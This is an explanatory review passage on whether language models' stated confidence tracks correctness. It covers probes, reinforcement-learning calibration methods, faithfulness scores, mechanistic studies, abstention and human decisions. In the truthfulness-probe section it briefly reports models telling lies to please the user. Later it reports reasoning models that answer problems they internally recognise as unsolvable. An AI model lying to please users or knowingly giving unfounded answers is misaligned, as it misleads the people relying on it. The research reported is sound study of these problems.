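In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) tested whether learned error prediction transfers in models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Like Yax and colleagues, they predicted success before the model answered, but did not change the model's weights. They averaged the model's activations separately for questions it got right and questions it got wrong, and used the difference between the two averages as the direction of correctness.

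They compared this probe with the model's stated confidence and with a classifier given only the question's text. The table shows AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B, with the probe and the classifier both trained on TriviaQA.

| Test questions | Probe | Text classifier | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.826 | 0.759 | 0.580 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.708 | 0.583 | 0.594 |
| Countries of cities | 0.880 | 0.672 | 0.694 |
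| Olympic gold medals | 0.770 | 0.568 | 0.665 |
| Simple arithmetic | 0.835 | 0.449 | 0.913 |
| GSM8K | 0.499 | 0.573 | 0.598 |

The text classifier can learn only which questions the model tends to get right, and Yax and colleagues think accuracy tracking is just that. The classifier transferred poorly. For the five smaller models, it beat the probe on TriviaQA but did worse on nearly all the unfamiliar factual questions. The probe's advantage on those questions would be expected if it detects something like consistency. The models' "I don't know" responses also had the lowest probe scores, so the probe seems to measure confidence. But Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues didn't test this interpretation by comparing the probe's scores with entropy.

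The probe failed on GSM8K with every model, scoring AUROCs of 0.50 to 0.60. GSM8K's school maths problems take several steps, and a probe that reads the activations before the first step can't detect a mistake the model will make later. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) also found that correctness probes failed on tasks very different from their training tasks, and that probes for different tasks had little in common.

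Probes of truthfulness give more encouraging results on a different question, which is whether a model's activations separate true statements from false ones. The statements are usually ones whose truth the model knows. In 2023, Marks and Tegmark reported directions in the activations that do this across datasets. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) found that the probes transferred substantially better than the statements' wording alone could explain. Their accuracy can still be poor. A probe trained on "larger than" statements classified only 7% of "smaller than" statements correctly with Llama-2-13B and 55% with the 70-billion-parameter version, where guessing would give 50%.

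*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) tested probes on Llama-3.3-70B. They transferred well among five types of truth but failed to detect lies told to please the user. Probes trained on all the domains together performed well on each one, so a shared direction exists, but training on one domain may not find it. Even a perfect probe of this kind would detect only statements that the model represents as false. If the model represents "Sydney is the capital of Australia" as true, the probe should classify it as true.

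### Reinforcement learning and reasoning

Yax and colleagues used supervised training, with no reasoning before the answer or the prediction. Reasoning could change the result if it brings out doubts that an immediate answer doesn't reveal.

Experiments with reinforcement learning haven't yet settled what trained confidence tracks on unfamiliar questions. RLCR ranked answers about as well on six unfamiliar datasets as on its training task. This could be because the model had learned to detect errors in general or because its confidence followed consistency. In *CALIBER* (2026), models with 7 and 30 billion parameters learned to state confidence on maths problems with reasoning. Their calibration also improved on TriviaQA and on GPQA's science questions. On SimpleQA, where accuracy was lowest, another method, DCPO-lite, had a lower ECE, but CALIBER ranked answers better. Neither ECE nor ranking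 shows whether the confidence follows accuracy or consistency.

To test whether confidence only reflects consistency, one could sample several answers per question, keep only the questions on which all the samples agree, and compute AUROC on those. If confidence reflects nothing more than consistency, the AUROC should be close to 0.5.

Reinforcement learning can also fail to teach a model to tell its right answers from its wrong ones, even on the training task. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* reports that common methods reduced the average calibration penalty without teaching this skill. The model kept stating a few high confidence values, on average fewer than 5.3 distinct values across eight responses to the same question. It therefore rarely gave wrong answers low confidence, which left the algorithm few examples of that behaviour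 to reinforce. Fine-tuning the model beforehand to use a wider range of values roughly doubled the number of distinct values and improved both the Brier score and AUROC.

The closest evidence on large reasoning models comes from *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026), which studied models without special calibration training. Each model answered a question and stated its confidence. Later, it saw its answer again and chose whether to give it to a user or say "I don't know". In four models that didn't reason first, including GPT-4o, confidence stated on a labelled scale predicted this choice better than it predicted correctness. The median difference in AUROC was 0.13, compared with 0.02 for token probabilities. Four reasoning models, including Kimi K2 and GPT-OSS-120B, showed the same pattern in their stated confidence.

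This difference could arise even if stated confidence were only an estimate of correctness, because the model might decline whenever that estimate is low. Kumaran therefore removed the part of stated confidence that token probabilities could explain. The remainder still predicted whether the model would stand by its answer, but hardly predicted whether the answer was correct. Yax and colleagues suggest that willingness to stand by an answer may be comparable to output consistency, though the two aren't the same.

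## Whether stated confidence is faithful, interpretable and useful

Even when a model's stated confidence tracks correctness well, it may not match the model's internal uncertainty or help people and systems make better decisions. If the model writes an analysis before stating its confidence, the analysis may also fail to explain the number.

### Comparing stated confidence with sampled answers

Stated confidence is called faithful if it matches the model's internal uncertainty. Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, turned this idea into a score. They sampled 20 further answers to each question and took the share that didn't contradict the original answer as the model's internal confidence. A judge model then rated the decisiveness of the original wording, meaning how probable a reader would think the claim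 was. The score averages over the claims in a response:

faithfulness = 1 − average of |decisiveness − internal confidence|

If 12 of the 20 sampled answers to "What is the capital of Australia?" are Canberra, the internal confidence is 0.6. The unhedged answer "It's Canberra" has a decisiveness of 1 and a faithfulness of 0.6. "I think it's Canberra, but I'm not sure" might have a decisiveness of 0.5 and a faithfulness of 0.9.

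The correct answer doesn't appear in this formula, so a faithful statement can be badly calibrated. For example, if 90% of a model's samples agree with its answer on each question in a set, but only 60% of its answers are correct, then stating 90% confidence is faithful but 30 percentage points too high.

| Stated confidence | Gap from internal confidence | Gap from accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0 | 0.3 |
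| 0.6 | 0.3 | 0 |

Suppose a model gives the same answer 90% of the time on a set of questions but is right on only 60% of them. Stating 0.9 would be faithful but overconfident, while stating 0.6 would be calibrated but unfaithful. Jenane and colleagues chose calibration over faithfulness by applying Platt scaling. Someone deciding whether to trust an answer needs the calibrated number, but the faithful number is more useful for predicting whether the model would give the same answer again.

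A model that nearly always agrees with itself could score well by always sounding certain. To prevent this, Yona and colleagues give every level of internal confidence from 0 to 1 equal weight in the score, so a model that always sounds certain scores 0.5. Without special instructions, the five models they tested scored between 0.52 and 0.57, because none of them hedged. The best score with a prompt that asked for hedging was 0.70, from Gemini Ultra on PopQA, whose questions often concern obscure people and things. With the same prompt, Gemini Ultra scored 0.59 on Natural Questions.

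A model that always expresses a confidence of 0.5 is off by 0.25 on average, so it scores 0.75. This trivial strategy scores much higher than the 0.5 that Yona and colleagues treat as the baseline, and higher than their best result.

*MetaFaith* (Liu, Yona and colleagues, 2025) extended the test to 16 models and ten datasets. Average scores were between 0.36 and 0.54 when models were not asked to express uncertainty, and between 0.50 and 0.62 with the best of five prompts for each dataset. The correlation between faithfulness and the ECE of the sampled confidence ranged from −0.31 to 0.58 across models and was weak for most, so neither measure can replace the other.

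Two methods meant to improve calibration appeared to damage faithfulness. GPT-4o-Mini's faithfulness score on PopQA fell from 0.57 to 0.13 with one method and to 0.21 with the other. Part of this drop is probably an artefact of how the score treats levels of internal confidence that contain no answers. If every level occurs in the data, even the worst possible wording scores about 0.25 on average for answers with a single claim. Lower scores suggest that empty levels counted as zero. Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026) also warn in *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* that the original score depends on how researchers treat empty levels. They use a revised version, cMFG*, which averages only over the range of internal confidence that a model actually shows. A model that always stated the middle of that range would still score at least 0.75.

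### Training a model to be faithful

Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026) train models directly for faithfulness in *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*. Their method, RLMF, has the model write a confidence for each sentence of its response. The main reward depends on how closely these numbers match the agreement among sampled responses, and further rewards cover correctness, calibration and format.

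The metacognitive part is a second judgement. The model predicts what share of its confidences are faithful, meaning within a set tolerance of the sampled agreement. The quality of this prediction is

Z = 1 − (predicted share − actual share)²

If a response is more faithful than its group's average, the algorithm multiplies the faithfulness part of its advantage by 1 + Z. Responses below the average keep their ordinary advantage.

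If three of a response's four confidences are faithful, the actual share is 0.75. When the model predicts 0.75, Z is 1 and the advantage doubles. When it predicts 0.25, Z is 0.75 and the advantage is still multiplied by 1.75. A response with above-average faithfulness therefore gets most of the extra weight even when the model judges itself poorly. Comparing RLMF with a constant multiplier would show how much the self-judgement contributes.

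The models first learned the output format through supervised fine-tuning, then trained on 2,000 PopQA questions. The table shows averages over ten datasets, with plain reinforcement learning as the comparison.

| Model and training | Faithfulness (cMFG*) | Correct (%) | Brier score of sampled confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, plain RL | 0.77 | 40 | 0.20 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, RLMF | 0.84 | 41 | 0.26 |
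| Qwen3-8B, plain RL | 0.51 | 59 | 0.26 |
| Qwen3-8B, RLMF | 0.83 | 57 | 0.19 |

The paper's headline gain of up to 63% is the rise in Qwen's average score from 0.51 to 0.83. On PopQA, Qwen improved only from 0.75 to 0.85. Most of the average gain came from datasets to which plain reinforcement learning had failed to transfer, such as HaluEval, a test of hallucination detection, where the score rose from 0.20 to 0.82. RLMF's clearest benefit for Qwen is therefore that faithfulness carries over to new tasks. Both RLMF models also beat the 0.75 that constant hedging can achieve, though by less than 0.1.

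The gain over the untrained models is harder to judge because the comparison may mix two versions of the measure. All ten scores for the untrained Llama model match, to two decimals, those in *MetaFaith*, which used the older version.

The Brier scores in the table measure how well the sampled confidence matches correctness, so they don't show whether the confidence number a user reads is calibrated. Llama's Brier score was worse after RLMF than after plain reinforcement learning, even though its faithfulness was higher.

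A more faithful model can also be less accurate. Gemini 3.1 Pro, prompted to hedge but not trained with RLMF, had a faithfulness of 0.70 and answered 78% of the questions correctly. Qwen3-8B with RLMF was more faithful but answered 57% correctly.

### Which internal uncertainty?

All of these scores use agreement among samples to measure the model's internal uncertainty. Gani and colleagues tested this approach on reasoning models by comparing three measures for the same text. The first combines token probabilities with the network's hidden states. The second is the token confidence score from DeepConf. For the third, the model continues its reasoning ten times from the same point, and a judge counts how many continuations agree with the original step.

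The results depended heavily on how confidence was measured. Across whole responses, the decisiveness of the wording correlated at 0.63 with token confidence but only 0.10 with agreement among continuations. Token confidence also has no upper limit, so Gani and colleagues divide it by 8 and cap the result at 1. This is a problem because a different divisor would change a model's faithfulness score even if its output stayed the same.

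They also compared ordinary models with versions fine-tuned on long reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1. After this training, Llama-3.1-8B hesitated and corrected itself more on SuperGPQA, a set of graduate-level questions. The decisiveness of its wording fell from 0.80 to 0.46, but its rescaled token confidence rose from 0.74 to 0.79. Prompts that had made ordinary models more faithful barely changed the average faithfulness of reasoning models.

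### Whether the analysis explains the number

Damani and colleagues tested how much RLCR's written analysis of possible errors helps by instructing the RLCR model to omit the analysis and the RLVR model to write one.

| Model | ECE, HotpotQA | ECE, other datasets | Tokens per HotpotQA response |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLCR with analysis | 0.03 | 0.21 | 249 |
| RLCR without analysis | 0.09 | 0.26 | 113 |
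| RLVR with analysis | 0.34 | 0.39 | 224 |
| RLVR without analysis | 0.37 | 0.46 | 92 |

The reward matters far more than the analysis. Without the analysis, RLCR keeps most of its advantage and its responses are less than half as long. However, the model wrote analyses throughout training, so some of the increase from 0.03 to 0.09 may come from the unfamiliar format. A model trained without analyses might do better or worse.

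The improvement doesn't show that the analysis describes how the model arrived at its number. The model might write that only one paragraph supports the answer and lower its confidence for that reason. But writing any analysis also gives the model more computation before it states a number, and may put the text in a cautious style that usually goes with lower numbers. Each of these would reduce an overconfident model's ECE. To tell them apart, researchers have to change the analysis and see whether the number changes.

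Damani and colleagues also sampled several analyses of the same answer. The stated confidence usually varied little, and averaging it across analyses improved the Brier score only modestly. The same weakness may have appeared in every analysis, or the confidence may have been largely fixed before the model wrote them.

In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) provide causal evidence that a model can form its confidence early. They gave Gemma 3 27B a question and its own earlier answer, and asked only for a confidence category. They then swapped activations between questions at the line break right after the answer. This moved the stated confidence towards that of the question the activations came from. Swapping them one token later had no such effect.

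Another experiment blocked the flow of information inside the network. When the position that produces the confidence could no longer read the question and answer directly, about 10% of the outputs changed, no more than in a control test. With a shorter prompt, blocking that position's access to the line break changed about 21%. The model therefore seems to evaluate its answer immediately after reading it, before it reaches the request for a number, and to retrieve the result later.

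Stated confidence reflects more than token probabilities, which explained only 10% of its variation. Activations at the line break explained 38%. Despite this additional information, stated confidence predicted correctness less well than the average log-probability of the answer's tokens, with an AUROC of 0.71 compared with 0.75.

These results don't rule out that RLCR's written analysis affects its confidence, for example by revising an early estimate. The main experiments suppressed written reasoning and used models with no special calibration training. Kumaran and colleagues also tested a reasoning model, Magistral Small. They found a similar signal after the answer, but also found confidence information spread through the reasoning.

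*Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) traces inflated confidence to a circuit, a small group of connected components in the network. Intervening on this circuit substantially improved calibration. If such a circuit raises the stated confidence, an analysis that covers only the evidence for the answer explains that confidence partially at best.

In *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence*, Yang, Han and colleagues (2026) tested two models that answer questions about images, Qwen3-VL-4B and a version of it trained by reinforcement learning to state calibrated confidence. They replaced the image description, the reasoning or the answer in each response with a different version, and measured how the probabilities of the possible confidence numbers changed. The table shows how often these probabilities barely changed.

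| Part replaced | Original model (%) | After calibration training (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Description of the image | about 40 | 82–90 |
| Reasoning | 18–23 | 34–48 |
| Answer | 58–72 | 78–89 |

The reasoning influenced stated confidence most in both models, but calibration training made that confidence less sensitive to every part. The comparison is imperfect because the original model stated one confidence and the calibrated model stated two, one for the image and one for the reasoning.

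In a second test, Yang and colleagues blocked the models' access to growing portions of their own responses. Confidence fell slightly until three-quarters of the response was hidden, then rose when all of it was hidden. They also measured confidence before and after phrases that signal doubt, such as "wait" and "let me recheck". The original model's confidence changed by no more than 0.02 in 78.5% of cases, compared with 49.0% for the calibrated model. Neither model's confidence fell consistently after these phrases.

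A model could produce these results and still be well calibrated if it judged how hard the question looks and stated its usual success rate on such questions. An 8-billion-parameter calibrated model had an ECE of only 0.081, yet its average confidence was higher when it couldn't read its own response. Hiding a whole response puts a model in an unusual situation, so the replacement test is probably better evidence. Both tests used models that process images. Running them on RLCR would show whether its analyses have more influence.

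### Voting and consistency between answers

Confidence can be useful to a system even if nobody can explain it, for example in voting. If three samples answer "Sydney" with a confidence of 0.3 each, and two answer "Canberra" with 0.8 and 0.7, a simple majority chooses Sydney. Weighting each vote by its confidence chooses Canberra instead, by 1.5 to 0.9.

Damani and colleagues tested confidence-weighted voting with the RLCR model they had trained on HotpotQA. On average over seven datasets, it was more accurate than simple majority voting, picking the single most confident answer, or either of two methods based on the probability of the generated text. In the DeepConf experiments, by contrast, weighting votes by token confidence without discarding any had almost no effect.

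Stated confidence can also be tested without an answer key, because if only one answer to a question can be right, the probabilities a model gives to different answers shouldn't add up to more than 1. Damani and colleagues sampled several responses per question, averaged the confidence for each distinct answer and added up the averages. RLCR's totals were close to 1 on HotpotQA but exceeded 1 on unfamiliar datasets, though by less than RLVR's.

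Damani and colleagues interpret these high totals as overconfidence, but a calibrated model can produce them too. For example, suppose every problem has two possible answers and a model gets each problem right in 70% of its attempts. If it always states a confidence of 0.7, it is perfectly calibrated over all its responses. But whenever both answers appear among the samples for a problem, their confidences add up to 1.4. Confidences from separate attempts therefore can't serve as a single set of probabilities for the possible answers, even when each is a reasonable estimate for its own attempt. To get such a set, a system has to combine the attempts first.

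### Declining to answer

A system can also withhold answers whose confidence is below a cut-off. The next table is for a hypothetical calibrated model that answers 100 questions, 40 with confidence 0.9, 30 with 0.7, 20 with 0.5 and 10 with 0.3.

| Cut-off | Questions answered | Wrong answers | Error rate (%) | Correct answers withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 90 | 23 | 26 | 3 |
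| 0.6 | 70 | 13 | 19 | 13 |
| 0.8 | 40 | 4 | 10 | 34 |

Raising the cut-off reduces both errors and the number of questions answered. Going from 0.6 to 0.8 avoids nine wrong answers but also withholds 21 correct ones. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the penalty for an error. If a wrong answer loses three times as many points as a right one gains, the rule from penalised quizzes gives a cut-off of 0.75. The system then answers only the first 40 questions, 36 of them correctly, and scores 36 − 3 × 4 = 24.

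Calibration matters here because the cut-off is calculated from the penalty for wrong answers. If the model stated 0.8 instead of 0.7 for the second group, those 30 answers would pass the cut-off, and the score would drop to 57 − 3 × 13 = 18. A developer with graded answers could correct this by raising the cut-off, but no cut-off can compensate for poor ranking.

Many real questions should not get a direct answer. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 datasets that include questions with unknown answers, missing details, false premises or outdated information. Larger models were hardly better at abstaining. Fine-tuning for reasoning made abstention worse by 24% on average, even in maths and science, where developers explicitly train these models.

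*Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models can internally recognise that a problem has no solution and still fail to abstain. In such cases, having software apply a cut-off to the model's stated confidence might work better than letting the model decide, but only if that number reflects what the model has recognised. RLCR's training gives little assurance of this, because every training question had a correct answer and none contained a false premise. A low error rate on ordinary questions therefore doesn't show that a cut-off will catch unanswerable ones.

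### Whether people decide better

Different readers take a phrase such as "highly likely" to mean different probabilities. A number avoids this ambiguity, though Yona and colleagues cite research suggesting that people find words more intuitive. RLMF can provide both numbers and words, because after training, another language model rewrites the response, replacing each number with a hedging phrase that suits the context.

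Human annotators preferred these rewritten responses to those of an earlier fine-tuning method, FUT, in 95% to 98% of comparisons, depending on whether they judged variety, naturalness, helpfulness or suitability. In *MetaFaith*, annotators preferred responses written with its prompts to those from a simple request to express uncertainty 83% of the time. These preferences don't show whether the wording helped anyone make a better decision.

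Yona and colleagues cite a 2024 user study by Kim and colleagues, which suggests that expressing uncertainty in words can reduce overreliance on language models among people looking for information. But people who rely less on a model do not necessarily make better decisions.

Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 70 right. In both rows of the table, it hedges 30 of its answers. A person accepts every answer without a hedge, works out the other 30 without the model's help, and gets half of those 30 right.

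| Which answers the model hedges | Correct among the 70 accepted | Correct among the 30 worked out alone | Total correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| A random 30 | 49 | 15 | 64 |
| 30 of which it got 20 wrong | 60 | 15 | 75 |

Someone who accepted every answer would get 70 right. The person relies on the model equally often in both rows, but random hedges lower the total and informative hedges raise it. The benefit also depends on how well the person does without the model. If they could get only 20% of the hedged questions right alone, even the informative hedges would lower the total to 66. Studies of confidence statements therefore need to measure the accuracy of people's final decisions as well as how often they follow the model.
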